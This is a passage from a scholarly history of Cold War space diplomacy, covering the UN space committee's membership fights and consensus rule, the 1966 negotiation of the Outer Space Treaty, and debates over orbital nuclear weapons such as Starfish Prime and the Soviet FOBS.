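By late November 1958 the superpowers agreed on what a United Nations space committee should study, but not on which countries should sit on it. The Soviet Union had dropped its demand about foreign bases but insisted on parity, meaning as many seats for the Soviet bloc as for the West. Its ambassador, Valerian Zorin, wanted eleven members: four from the Soviet bloc (the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania), four from what he counted as the West (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Argentina), and three neutrals (India, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, which joined Egypt and Syria). According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Zorin argued that only two countries were exploring space in practice, and that without their mutual consent "there would be no cooperation". The American ambassador, Henry Cabot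 Lodge, answered that the United Nations had never had "two sides". He wanted a committee that resembled the General Assembly and included the countries best able to contribute.

Each principle suited the government that proposed it. Western countries could usually win a vote in the United Nations in 1958, so they could have regularly outvoted the Soviet Union on a committee modelled on the General Assembly.

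Lodge's list of eighteen did not really resemble the Assembly either. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk 2025, *Leiden Journal of International Law*) uses records from eighteen archives to reconstruct how governments chose the members. Western officials said they had looked for scientific capacity, sometimes described as taking part in the IGY, but about 80 per cent of United Nations members had taken part, so this cannot have been the real test. Washington let the Latin American countries pick three members from among themselves, but nobody consulted Asian or African governments.

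In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, the State Department told its delegates to hold a "firm line" against parity. It also wanted a temporary committee, which could study the subject without settling anything. Nagai's *U.S. Space Policy and the Establishment of the United Nations Committee* (2021) explains that the Eisenhower administration feared a permanent agency would reach hasty legal conclusions and interfere with U.S. reconnaissance satellites.

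Burma, India and the United Arab Republic made a last attempt to avoid a split. They proposed that the First Committee, which handles the Assembly's political business, ask the superpowers to agree on an approach and report back. On 24 November the First Committee rejected this by 25 votes to 14, with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations report. It then approved the list of eighteen members by 51 votes to 9, with 21 abstentions. All nine votes against the list came from the Soviet bloc. The First Committee also approved the whole American-backed text by 54 votes to 9, with 18 abstentions.

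The General Assembly did not adopt the text until 13 December, which left time for a compromise. In another telegram to the mission that month, the U.S. Department of State judged that Moscow would accept nothing less than parity. As a fallback, it authorised its delegates to add Romania, Austria and one more Western European country if the Soviet Union promised to take a real part in the work. It refused to drop Australia, which Moscow wanted removed. In the end, the list stayed at eighteen countries.

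### Thirteen members at work

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Poland refused to attend. *SPS International Agreements* quotes the Soviet complaint that the committee was "one-sided and heavily weighted in favor of the Western powers". India and the United Arab Republic stayed away too, because they thought the committee could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union. Van Eijk adds that they did not want to appear partisan. That left thirteen members: the United States, eleven of its allies and partners, and Sweden.

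The delegations met in New York in May and June 1959. The American delegation arrived with a draft report. A working group of Britain, France, Mexico and Japan approved the American position within twelve days, but Iran and Australia objected that the draft claimed to speak for everyone.

Argentina had a different complaint, about the draft's comparison of space with the sea "and other regions of the Earth". Its delegate insisted on deleting the last phrase in case it meant the polar regions. According to *The United Nations Ad Hoc Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (1959), a note on the session in *The American Journal of International Law*, he argued that Antarctic territory was under national sovereignty and so could not be compared with space. His government was then negotiating the Antarctic Treaty in Washington and did not want the report to weaken its Antarctic claim.

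Lodge had won the vote, but the committee could not do what he wanted it to do. The thirteen participating countries produced their report on time, but the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite, had no part in it and no reason to follow it.

### A larger committee that did not work

On 12 December 1959 the General Assembly replaced the temporary body with the permanent Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The resolution, United Nations (1959), named 24 members to serve in 1960 and 1961. They were the temporary body's 18 members, four more Soviet allies (Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania), and Austria and Lebanon.

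The table sorts the seats by political alignment. The Western group consists of the United States and the eleven partners that kept participating in 1959.

| | Western | Soviet bloc | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal, November 1958 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Temporary committee, December 1958 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Permanent committee, December 1959 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| After Resolution 1721, December 1961 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 28 |

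The 1959 list was a compromise. The Soviet bloc more than doubled its seats but was well short of parity, while the Western share fell from two thirds to half. The superpowers cut Yugoslavia, Ireland, Indonesia, Tunisia and several other candidates to keep the committee small. According to van Eijk, Washington would support only countries that had voted to keep the People's Republic of China out of the United Nations, and Moscow only those that had voted to let it in.

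Even with more seats, the committee did nothing of substance in 1960 or 1961 because the superpowers still disagreed about how it should operate. With 7 votes out of 24, the Soviet Union would still lose any vote in which the West could win over one or two neutral countries. When the First Committee discussed the deadlock in December 1961, one delegate opposed any formal change in voting procedure as a step back to the era of the League of Nations, according to the United Nations record. The League had generally required unanimity, so he was evidently opposing some form of that rule.

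By then the members' terms were about to run out, so the Assembly had to act or let the committee lapse. On 20 December 1961 it adopted Resolution 1721, which extended the committee's life, enlarged it to 28 members and told it to meet by the end of March 1962. The resolution also declared that international law applied in space and that no state could appropriate a celestial body. The Assembly also asked states to report promptly any object they launched into orbit to the United Nations, where the Secretary-General would keep a public register. The request was not binding and did not specify what a state had to report, so either superpower could register a spy satellite without revealing its purpose.

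The four new members were Chad, Morocco, Sierra Leone and Mongolia. Many African countries had recently joined the United Nations, and a committee without them was becoming hard to defend. Van Eijk describes how the great powers chose the three African members in the last weeks of a crowded session. France consulted its former colonies, which reportedly picked Chad. Nigeria was keen to join, and both superpowers supported it until shortly before the vote, when Moscow apparently vetoed it. Officials then changed "Nigeria" to "Sierra Leone" by hand on draft resolutions that had already gone to the printer. One draft, the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, still lists Ghana, but nobody had asked its government until hours before the vote, and it declined.

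### The chair's statement of March 1962

Franz Matsch of Austria, who had written the First Committee's report on the 1958 quarrel, became chair of COPUOS. The vice-chair was Romanian and the rapporteur Brazilian, so each political group held one office. On 19 March 1962, Matsch announced that the members had agreed in informal consultations to aim to run the committee and its subcommittees so that it could "reach agreement in its work without need for voting". He asked whether anyone objected, and the consensus rule took effect without a vote.

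Consensus was an aim rather than a formal rule, and any member could still have demanded a vote. The United Nations report on the committee's first year nevertheless cites the statement as the basis of the committee's work. The committee also set up two subcommittees, one legal and one scientific and technical, and gave every member a seat on both, which avoided another dispute over membership. The subcommittees first met in Geneva in 1962, according to *COPUOS History* by UNOOSA, the UN office that serves as the committee's secretariat. The United Nations record of the legal subcommittee's first session shows that it also sought consensus.

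The distribution of seats suggests why Moscow accepted. It had wanted parity so that nobody could outvote it, and consensus gave it the same protection with only 8 of 28 seats. It could therefore drop a demand that most governments disliked without losing anything. *The Province of All Mankind* adds that the Soviet Union joined the committee to resist American reconnaissance from space, which it could do more effectively from inside.

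The United States had resisted parity partly because it could expect to win votes, but by 1962 it was less sure of that. It and its partners held 12 of the 28 seats, while the Soviet bloc and the unaligned members together held 16. If those 16 had supported a ban on all military satellites, as India's calls for a fully demilitarized space would have required, they could have adopted it by vote over American objections. Under the consensus rule, an American objection would have blocked it. Officials in Washington worried about this kind of outcome. In April 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, complained that United Nations committees might seriously water down American policy in space.

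Each superpower gave up the chance to outvote the other in return for protection against being outvoted. This trade fits the strategic explanation of the treaties well, since neither side had to trust the other or share its aims. The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had made a similar choice by requiring every consultative party to approve a decision.

### What consensus achieved

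Defenders of consensus usually argue that it produced treaties the space powers were willing to join. The Outer Space Treaty was the first of four space treaties that the United Nations adopted unanimously. A majority can pass a text but cannot make a government sign it, and the 1958 vote had shown what happened when the majority went ahead without Moscow. Under consensus, a text had to be acceptable to both superpowers before it left the committee. That did not guarantee they would ratify it, and neither superpower joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, which the committee had approved by consensus.

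Consensus also gave every other member a veto, at least formally. Nandasiri Jasentuliyana, a former head of the UN office that serves the committee, credited consensus with enabling small and developing countries to take part in making space law. The lawyers Francis Lyall and Paul Larsen argue that countries with space programmes could not get what they wanted without the consent of countries that had no such programmes. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, praises the committee for keeping to consensus while adapting to changes in space activity.

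The veto's drawback is that any member can stop a decision that all the others want. SpaceQ's *The final session of the 61st meeting of the United Nations Committee* points out that one country can block even a recommendation that nobody could enforce. The outgoing chair, David Kendall, told the same session that the need for compromise was the committee's greatest strength.

### Who could use the veto

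Van Eijk doubts that the smaller members really had a veto. A state had to be present to object, and the chair counted silence as agreement. In June 1962 Chad's only representative at the scientific subcommittee was Adam Malick Sow, who was also Chad's ambassador to Washington and its delegate to another United Nations committee. He left two weeks early to prepare for the General Assembly. Chad spoke only twice in the committee and its legal subcommittee during the decade, and missed all their sessions in 1966, when they worked on the Outer Space Treaty.

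The superpowers often fixed meetings at short notice and moved them between New York and Geneva, which was expensive for small delegations. Segregation made it harder for African embassies in the United States to house staff, and they depended on the State Department for help. In 1963 the choice between New York and Geneva delayed the committee for three weeks and nearly ended the practice of consensus. Sierra Leone's delegate, Gershon Collier, said that his country would lose something either way but would "go along with the majority view". He could have objected, but a small country that stopped the committee's work risked its foreign trade and aid. Van Eijk adds that such countries also had the most to lose from any delay in making space law.

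The committee also adopted its reports by consensus, so a proposal could be left out of them. In 1964 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, complained that the draft report omitted his suggestion to reserve space exclusively for peaceful purposes, even though he believed the suggestion had been popular.

Van Eijk's most serious charge is that the real bargaining took place outside the committee. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed privately, and then each consulted its allies. The United States went to Britain, Canada and Australia before its other partners. India, Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone belonged to neither group of allies and saw a draft only when it reached the committee. By then, an amendment would have reopened a deal that most members had already accepted. In 1963 the American and Soviet negotiators agreed to resist changes to their draft declaration on space law.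 Adlai Stevenson, then the American ambassador, later told the First Committee that the draft had not been written "by secret agreement reached behind closed doors".

The evidence for these private talks is strong, because much of it comes from American and British officials describing their own methods. Whether the consensus rule caused the talks is less clear. The superpowers had begun bargaining privately over the committee's membership in August 1958, more than three years before Matsch's statement, and the Antarctic governments had drafted their treaty in secret without any United Nations committee. The superpowers would probably have been just as eager to settle matters between themselves if the committee had made decisions by vote.

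Consensus made a private deal between the superpowers harder to undo, because either one could block an amendment that the rest of the committee wanted. It also helped them keep the committee small. After 1961, the committee admitted no new members until 1974, by which time the United Nations had concluded three space treaties and nearly finished a fourth.

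## The negotiation of the Outer Space Treaty, 1963–1967

The superpowers settled much of the Outer Space Treaty three years before they negotiated it. On 13 December 1963, the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1962, the Declaration of Legal Principles. It had passed a resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit two months earlier. The declaration set out most of the rules that the treaty later made binding, including freedom to explore space, a ban on national claims to territory there, liability for damage, and help for astronauts, whom it called "envoys of mankind". It also made each state responsible for its national activities in space and kept a spacecraft under the jurisdiction of its own country.

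A Soviet draft would have reserved space activities "solely and exclusively" for states, while the United States expected private companies to play a large part. Under the compromise, which later became Article VI of the treaty, companies may operate in space, but their governments must authorise and supervise them and take responsibility for what they do. The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) calls this a unique innovation in international law.

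The Declaration did not bind states as a treaty would. Dembling and Arons (1967), both NASA lawyers, treat it in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* as evidence of customary law, the rules that bind states because states already follow them as law. For the next two years the legal subcommittee of COPUOS worked on the narrower subjects of rescuing astronauts and liability for damage, and by October 1965 it had almost finished a draft on rescue.

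### Why governments wanted binding law by 1966

Rules for the Moon had not seemed urgent. In 1959, the temporary United Nations committee concluded that the settlement of celestial bodies was too far off to be a priority. As late as December 1965, the General Assembly asked the subcommittee to consider turning the 1963 principles into a treaty only "in the future as appropriate". That month, Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Assembly that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years.

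In early February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon and sent back photographs of the surface. The American Surveyor 1 landed there in early June. Both countries were preparing to send people, and if a crew claimed the ground it stood on, other governments could cite only non-binding resolutions against the claim. Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* quotes a State Department paper warning that such claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth".

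American officials also thought a treaty would restrain Moscow more than a United Nations resolution could. An article from the time, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), argued that the Soviet Union had been far more reluctant to violate treaties than UN resolutions.

President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, between the two landings. In the *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration* (1966), which his deputy press secretary read out in San Antonio, Texas, he said, "We should not lose time." Johnson wanted the Moon and other celestial bodies to be free for all countries to explore, with no claims of sovereignty, no weapons of mass destruction, no weapons tests and no military manoeuvres. He also wanted freedom of research, studies on how to avoid contamination, and help among astronauts.

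Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, replied on 30 May with a request to put a treaty on the General Assembly's agenda. The title of his proposed item referred to the "Exploration and Conquest of the Moon", but his four principles were close to Johnson's. He added a ban on military bases, which was not on Johnson's list. The Soviet government at first wanted to wait for the Assembly in September, but on 17 June it suggested starting even earlier than 12 July, the date the United States had proposed. The two governments agreed to start on 12 July in Geneva, the Soviet choice.

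The Moon landings explain this hurry better than they explain the ban on claims. Deudney argues that each side gave up its claims because neither knew who would win the race to the Moon. That argument has to apply to 1961 and 1963, when both governments had already accepted the ban in resolutions. By 1966 they were deciding whether to make it binding.

### What the drafts had in common

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted their drafts on the same day, 16 June 1966. Goldberg later estimated that the two drafts already agreed on four fifths of the content, which is plausible because both had copied so much from earlier texts. Dembling and Arons found that provisions in each draft, such as those on peaceful use and freedom of research, were "quite obviously based" on the Antarctic Treaty.

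No government had claimed any part of the Moon, so the drafters could ban claims outright. They did not need an equivalent of the most complicated article in the Antarctic Treaty, which protects existing claims. A Soviet probe carrying the Soviet flag had struck the Moon in 1959, and lawyers had discussed whether this had any legal effect, but the Soviet government never tried to base a claim on it. Disagreement over nuclear explosions had nearly blocked the Antarctic Treaty, but the test ban of 1963 had already prohibited them on celestial bodies.

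The first three articles of the treaty came almost entirely from the Soviet draft, which had taken most of them from the Declaration. Article II, on non-appropriation, took only a few minutes of debate. The two governments disagreed mainly on the four subjects in the table.

| | American position | Soviet position | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
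| Reports to the United Nations | Required | Not in the Soviet draft | Required as far as is feasible and practicable |
| Access to installations on celestial bodies | Full access at all times | Visits on a basis of reciprocity | Visits on a basis of reciprocity, with reasonable advance notice |
| Tracking stations on Earth | Each host country decides | A host that helps one party must help all equally | A host must consider requests equally but may refuse |

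The easiest question to settle was which areas the treaty would cover. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico joined the Soviet Union's allies in supporting the Soviet draft, and some delegates argued that several articles would be very hard to apply if they stopped at the surface of the Moon. The United States accepted the broader Soviet scope, which, according to Buono, did not interfere with any American plans. In return, the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, offered to consider American provisions missing from his own draft, in particular those on reporting and on free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

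The wider scope mattered for arms control. Buono writes that both drafts banned nuclear weapons in space, but a treaty limited to celestial bodies could hardly have covered Earth orbit. Without the change, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit would have remained a resolution. The Foreign Service Journal article lists three provisions that went beyond the State Department's first plans: that ban, the ban on military activity on celestial bodies, and the right to visit installations there.

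### How tracking stations and lunar visits became one bargain

A ground station can follow a spacecraft only while the spacecraft is above the horizon, so a space programme needs stations in many parts of the world. At least twenty countries were helping the United States track its flights. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to say that any country giving tracking facilities to one party must give them to all parties on equal terms. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, feared that America's allies, which he called its "relatives", would admit American engineers and turn away Soviet ones.

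The same principle had already come up in the debate on Article I. The Soviet draft opened space to all states "without discrimination of any kind". An American delegate thought these words redundant beside "on a basis of equality", but Soviet allies compared them to a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires a country to offer all its treaty partners the trade terms it offers any one of them. The United States accepted the phrase in Article I because it gave up nothing by doing so. If the principle had applied to tracking stations, Brazil or Australia would have had to offer other states the same terms as any state whose station it admitted to its territory.

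The other dispute was about future bases on the Moon. The Americans wanted inspectors to have full access to them at all times, much as they had in Antarctica. The Soviets would allow visits only "on a basis of reciprocity". They argued that unannounced visitors could endanger a base's crew and interrupt its work, a reasonable concern where people depend on an airtight shelter. The Americans suspected that the Soviets were again trying to avoid inspection. If the Soviet Union never asked to see an American base, it might claim that the United States had no right to see a Soviet one.

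The bargaining over these two subjects went through several stages:

- July and early August: The subcommittee discusses tracking stations in Geneva. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all have tracking agreements with the United States, oppose the Soviet proposal. Goldberg describes the reaction as a "hailstorm". The session ends on 4 August without agreement on tracking or visits.
- 14 September: With the talks now in New York, the Soviet Union calls equal tracking facilities a "test of sincerity". Eleven of the subcommittee's 28 members object at once, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Demand On Space Shots*, and several delegates lose hope of an early agreement.
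- 22 September: Secretary of State Dean Rusk tells Gromyko that he can offer the Soviet Union facilities on American soil but cannot commit other countries. If Moscow insists, he warns, the two superpowers might be the only states to sign. Goldberg offers a clause under which states would "consider" requests for facilities. Gromyko answers that the Americans need to "show more imagination".
- 4 October: Moscow accepts two other American compromises and proposes its own softer wording on tracking, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson*.
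- By early December: Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, gives up the demand for equal access to tracking stations. The United States accepts that visits to installations on the Moon will depend on reciprocity and "reasonable advance notice".

Buono describes the last step as an exchange, but he also gives reasons why the Soviet Union might have dropped its demand anyway. It had lost the argument among the host countries, whose signatures the treaty needed. Soviet officials had realised that a rule of equal access might entitle the United States to tracking stations on Soviet territory. State Department officials suspected that the demand was meant to delay the talks. Moscow may therefore have gained a concession on inspection by giving up something it could not get or had not seriously wanted.

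The American concession also had no immediate effect, because neither country had a base on the Moon. Its later effect would depend on what "reciprocity" meant, which the negotiators left open. If the Soviet Union had built a lunar base in the 1970s, American astronauts could have walked over the ground around it, since Article I guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. To enter the base, they would have needed to give notice, and the Soviet government might have argued that it could refuse because it had never asked to visit an American base. Dembling and Arons acknowledged in 1967 that the reciprocity clause might limit free access, depending on how governments read it.

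### Why the Vietnam War made Washington hurry

After the Geneva session, Rusk told Goldberg to settle the remaining points as soon as possible, to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam. He also wanted an agreement before anyone could complicate the treaty by raising communications satellites. But he told Goldberg not to give up the American position on the most important issues, including access to installations on the Moon. The United States nevertheless accepted weaker terms on access by December, perhaps partly because it wanted a quick treaty.

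In its memorandum for Johnson's meeting with Gromyko on 10 October, the State Department advised him to show the Soviets and the rest of the world that he was seeking peace in Vietnam, and to show Moscow that the United States still wanted to ease tension despite the war. It also advised him to worsen the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. The department expected the meeting alone to lead Beijing to accuse Moscow of colluding with Washington. An agreement on space served all three aims without requiring either government to change its policy in Vietnam.

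An essay in The Space Review attributes Johnson's proposal in May to his concern that the cost of the war might lose him the race to the Moon. The memorandum does not mention this motive, but it shows only what officials wanted in October, so the two accounts do not conflict. Neither motive explains the origin of the idea of a treaty, which Goldberg had already raised in December 1965 as a legal problem that would soon need an answer.

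The Vietnam War gave Moscow reason to hesitate, because it was supporting North Vietnam and an agreement with Washington would invite Chinese criticism. American officials thought the Soviets were using the dispute over tracking stations to stall until political conditions improved. Yet Moscow reached an agreement in December 1966, while the war was still escalating. *The Wall Street Journal* concluded that the Soviets did not feel obliged to refuse all agreements with the United States until the war ended.

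### What other states obtained

In the best-known change, Brazil got the promise of benefits for all countries moved from the preamble of the Soviet draft to Article I. India, Egypt, Czechoslovakia and Hungary supported the move, and both superpowers agreed to it. The two superpowers had referred to the benefit of all in their drafts partly to discourage poorer countries from asking for more.

More specific demands failed. Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, proposed that countries with space programmes undertake "to accord facilities and to provide possibilities to the non-space powers". The final text left out this commitment, which would have given other states something definite to ask for. Egypt also wanted to forbid satellites from broadcasting "hostile propaganda", but the delegates replaced the proposed ban with milder language about friendly relations between nations.

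India called the lack of a ban on conventional weapons in space "disastrous". Mongolia, a Soviet ally, agreed and warned that allowing the use of military equipment would open the way to more weapons, but the superpowers did not change the text.

Liberia's president, William Tubman, told the United Nations that humanity should stop exploring space for up to ten years. Liberia did not sit on the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), but he urged other African states to lead the negotiations. He called the space programmes a "hollow quest for knowledge" and compared them to earlier inventions that had caused suffering, such as the cotton gin, which helped spread slavery. He argued that poor countries would share in any catastrophe, so they should have an equal part in the decision. The moratorium had no chance because both superpowers were committed to landing on the Moon.

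Buono counts several parts of the treaty as successes for developing countries: the benefit clause, the ban on claims, the reference to the United Nations Charter and the right of host countries to decide on tracking stations. The ban on claims and the reference to the Charter were already in the 1961 resolution and the two drafts, so only the benefit clause and the right of host countries depended on pressure during the talks. Host countries such as Brazil had a stronger position because the superpowers needed their land, while Chad and Sierra Leone had little to bargain with.

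This partly supports van Eijk, who argues that the superpowers prevented developing countries from participating meaningfully in making space law. But Brazil's success shows that a country without a launcher could change the treaty's text, at least when the change was general enough for the superpowers to accept.

### Unanimous votes

On 30 November Goldberg reported that the subcommittee, under its Polish chair Manfred Lachs, still had several legal problems to solve. According to the U.S. State Department, these included the return of astronauts, the definition of outer space and rules for activities that might affect another state's territory. The negotiators never defined where space begins. Johnson announced an agreed text on 8 December, and the First Committee approved it unanimously on 17 December. Two days later the General Assembly unanimously endorsed it and asked the United States,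 the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to open it for signature.

Sixty-two countries signed the treaty in the three capitals on 27 January 1967. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in March and April. Some senators doubted that the United States could detect violations, and Strom Thurmond of South Carolina said the treaty was "nothing more than a scrap of paper" to the Soviet Union.

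The committee's chair, J. William Fulbright, and Senator Albert Gore worried about Brazil's clause, and asked Goldberg whether it would oblige the United States to share its communications satellites, including military ones. Goldberg replied that Article I stated general goals, and that sharing any particular satellite would need a separate agreement. The committee then recorded its understanding that the United States kept the right to decide how it shared the benefits of its space activities. Brazil had moved the promise into the binding part of the treaty, but the American government did not accept that this created a specific duty to share anything.

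The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 0 on 25 April. In 1960, 29 senators had voted to postpone the Antarctic Treaty, when some members of Congress still wanted to claim territory on the continent. No comparable group wanted to claim the Moon, and in Buono's view no senator wanted to be seen voting against a ban on nuclear weapons in space.

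## Whether the superpowers gave up anything they wanted

Sceptics explain both treaties in the same way: the superpowers banned what neither of them could use, so they lost nothing by signing. This is hard to test as a single claim, because a government can give up three quite different things:

- A useless thing is one for which the people who would have used it saw no purpose.
- A doubtful option is one whose value nobody could yet judge, so that giving it up was a risk.
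- A wanted thing is one that a government was already doing or had decided to do.

The sceptics are right only if everything the treaties banned was useless.

The ban on military bases in Antarctica supports the view that the superpowers gave up little they wanted. No government is known to have planned a war there, and even Admiral Burke, who wanted to keep the Soviet Union out, doubted that bases there were practical. The ban probably restricted Argentina and Britain more than the superpowers, since Argentina and Britain had both used force on the Antarctic Peninsula.

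The other Antarctic bans fit less well with the claim that the superpowers gave up nothing they wanted. The American delegation defended civilian nuclear explosions without knowing whether any American agency wanted to carry one out, so it is unclear whether that ban gave up anything the United States wanted. The United States had wanted to make a territorial claim, which the National Security Council approved in 1957, though Dulles later decided that it would cause more trouble than it was worth.

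### Why satellites looked like poor bombers

A bomb released from a satellite keeps circling the Earth at the satellite's speed until an engine slows it down. The launching rocket therefore has to lift fuel for the descent, which leaves less room for the warhead than on an ordinary missile. A satellite in low orbit also passes near any one target only a few times a day, so a country would need many of them to be sure of having one near the target when it wanted to strike.

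From the start, American studies found satellites unpromising as weapons, as Buono recounts in his book chapter *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025). In 1946 engineers at the Douglas Aircraft Company concluded that an operator could bring a satellite down on a target, but that it would be more useful for reconnaissance, weather forecasting and communications. At a 1949 conference, experts from the Rand Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, agreed that atomic warheads were too heavy for the rockets of the day. A 1955 National Security Council report said a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. Eisenhower's science advisers dismissed satellite bombers and lunar bases in March 1958.

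The objection about weight did not last. In August 1960 the Soviet Union put a capsule of about 4,500 kilograms, carrying dogs, into orbit and landed it within about eleven kilometres of its target. Donald Putt, a retired American general, concluded that Moscow could now deliver a nuclear weapon from orbit. In September 1962 the Pentagon announced that it had no plans for orbital bombs, but Deputy Secretary Gilpatric said only that they made no military sense "in the foreseeable future".

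### What the Air Force wanted to keep open

In 1958, while Putt was still in the Air Force, he and General Curtis LeMay argued that research on orbital bombing should start at once, in case the Soviet Union was already working on it. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, forbade the Air Force even to consider bombardment in its plans. Eisenhower still allowed some preliminary research on space weapons, and Rand spent two years on the subject. Rand reported to Congress that dropping a warhead straight down from orbit would take far too much fuel, but that the problem became "entirely reasonable" if the warhead could descend over several thousand miles.

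The Air Force's missile division began its own studies, with titles such as *Strategic Orbital System* and *Earth Satellite Weapon System*. Its study of a lunar observatory included plans for nuclear weapons, and the Army designed a lunar base, Project Horizon. In mid-1959 another Air Force team, which included the young astronomer Carl Sagan, finished a report on exploding an atomic bomb on the Moon. The explosion was intended partly to impress the world after Sputnik. According to Buono, technical limits, tight budgets and public opinion stopped the most ambitious of these schemes.

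Armed forces study many weapons they never ask to build, so the studies alone are weak evidence of what they wanted. The Joint Chiefs' objections in 1962 are better evidence, because the Chiefs had to explain what the United States would lose under a ban. They expected that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles launched from land and submarines. They also feared that a ban without inspection would let the Soviet Union develop such a weapon in secret while the United States developed none. A year later they tried to word the ban so that small nuclear weapons in orbit would remain legal. The Chiefs evidently saw some use for orbital weapons, though they had no programme to build any.

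In a chapter on bombardment satellites in Goldsen's *Outer space in world politics* (1963), the economist and leading nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling objected to how people argued about the ban. Many supporters treated it as a test of whether governments were serious about disarmament. Schelling thought this was lazy, because it avoided asking what the weapons would do. He agreed that satellites would not replace missiles, submarines or bombers. But a country that deters attack by threatening to strike back needs some of its weapons to survive a surprise attack, and bombs in orbit would be one more force the attacker had to destroy. They might therefore make Khrushchev less confident that a surprise attack would succeed. If so, Schelling argued, governments should not rule them out.

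This weakens the sceptics' technical evidence, since a weapon can be less accurate than a missile and still be useful if it is harder to destroy. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made the opposing case in 1963. It expected each new weapon in space to lead the other side to build a counter-weapon, which would prompt a further response, until neither government could control the process. Schelling considered what orbital bombs would add to existing forces, while the agency considered how the Soviet Union would respond to them. Both arguments depend on the bombs having some military effect, since a useless weapon would neither deter an attack nor start an arms race.

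### What Starfish Prime did to satellites

The superpowers were already exploding nuclear weapons in space when they agreed to stop. Between 1958 and 1962 the United States carried out five such tests, three of them in Project Argus, and the Soviet Union carried out four. Soviet engineers were developing a missile defence for Moscow that would use nuclear warheads, and they needed to know how the explosions would affect their own electronics. In one test over Kazakhstan in October 1962, the electromagnetic pulse sent a powerful current through more than 500 kilometres of telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

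The largest of the nine tests was Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. In Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, streetlamps went out, burglar alarms rang and telephone service failed. The explosion also released a cloud of high-energy electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Each time a satellite crossed the belt, it took another dose of radiation, and its solar cells gradually lost power.

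The radiation damaged at least six satellites: four American, one Soviet and Britain's first, Ariel 1. One of the American satellites, Telstar 1, relayed the first live television broadcasts across the Atlantic. It was launched the day after the explosion, so it flew into radiation that was already there. Buono mistakenly writes that it was broadcasting the day before the explosion. The Pentagon also had to postpone the launch of a mapping satellite.

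Byers and Boley (2023) emphasise in *Space Security* that tests in space damaged satellites indiscriminately. A government that tested there harmed its own satellites along with everyone else's. If it stopped testing alone, it would still lose satellites to its rival's tests, so it had a reason to want an agreement. Both superpowers were also coming to depend on reconnaissance satellites, so the damage became more serious for them each year.

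Talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty began four years before Starfish Prime, mainly because of fallout, so Byers and Boley go too far when they say that the explosion prompted the negotiations. The explosion better explains why neither government tried to keep space out of the ban.

Starfish Prime was also a military success because it showed that one explosion could disable many satellites. The Air Force used the results in Program 437, the anti-satellite programme that Kennedy made a top priority in August 1963, the month of the test ban treaty. The two governments gave up further tests, which their armed forces valued, but kept what they had learned from earlier ones.

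### How the Soviet orbital missile worked

The fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) is the strongest evidence against the view that orbital weapons had no military value. The Soviet Union started one design in 1961 and another in 1962, then dropped both in 1965 for a third, a modified version of its largest intercontinental missile. *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025), another chapter of Buono's book, dates the first tests to December 1965 at the latest. That month the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, complained that a planned American space station would study nuclear bombardment from orbit, according to a paper the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) released in 2015. Time's *The Space Bomb* reported that American experts tracked eleven launches from 17 September 1966 onwards. The series began while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the Outer Space Treaty in New York, and the first full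 success came two days before the Soviet Union signed it.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described the Soviet weapon to reporters on 3 November 1967. According to the Pentagon's transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls in an arc. The Soviet missile would enter an orbit about 160 kilometres up, and an engine would slow it so that it dropped out of orbit before it had circled the Earth once. It could approach from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north. Nobody could tell where it would land until the engine fired, about three minutes before impact.

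In exchange for these advantages, the missile could carry only a fraction of its normal payload and was much less accurate, so it could not reliably destroy American missiles in their silos. McNamara thought its most likely targets were the roughly forty bases of the American bomber force, because bombers could escape if they had about fifteen minutes' warning. He added that new radars able to detect missiles beyond the horizon would restore that warning time. The United States had considered building a similar weapon some years earlier and decided against it.

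Two White House advisers disagreed about the weapon in memoranda that the LBJ Library has published in *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025). Robert Ginsburgh feared a "pindown" attack, in which the Soviet Union would explode a warhead over the American missile fields every two minutes so that missiles could not safely launch. Orbital missiles would do this for about 35 minutes, and ordinary missiles for the rest of the ten hours that Soviet bombers needed to reach and destroy the silos. Spurgeon Keeny answered that this would use up much of the Soviet missile force without hitting anything, while American bombers and submarines struck back. Ginsburgh agreed that the Soviet Union would not escape retaliation, but he still thought the weapon might make a surprise attack more tempting, and that building it was "not militarily irrational".

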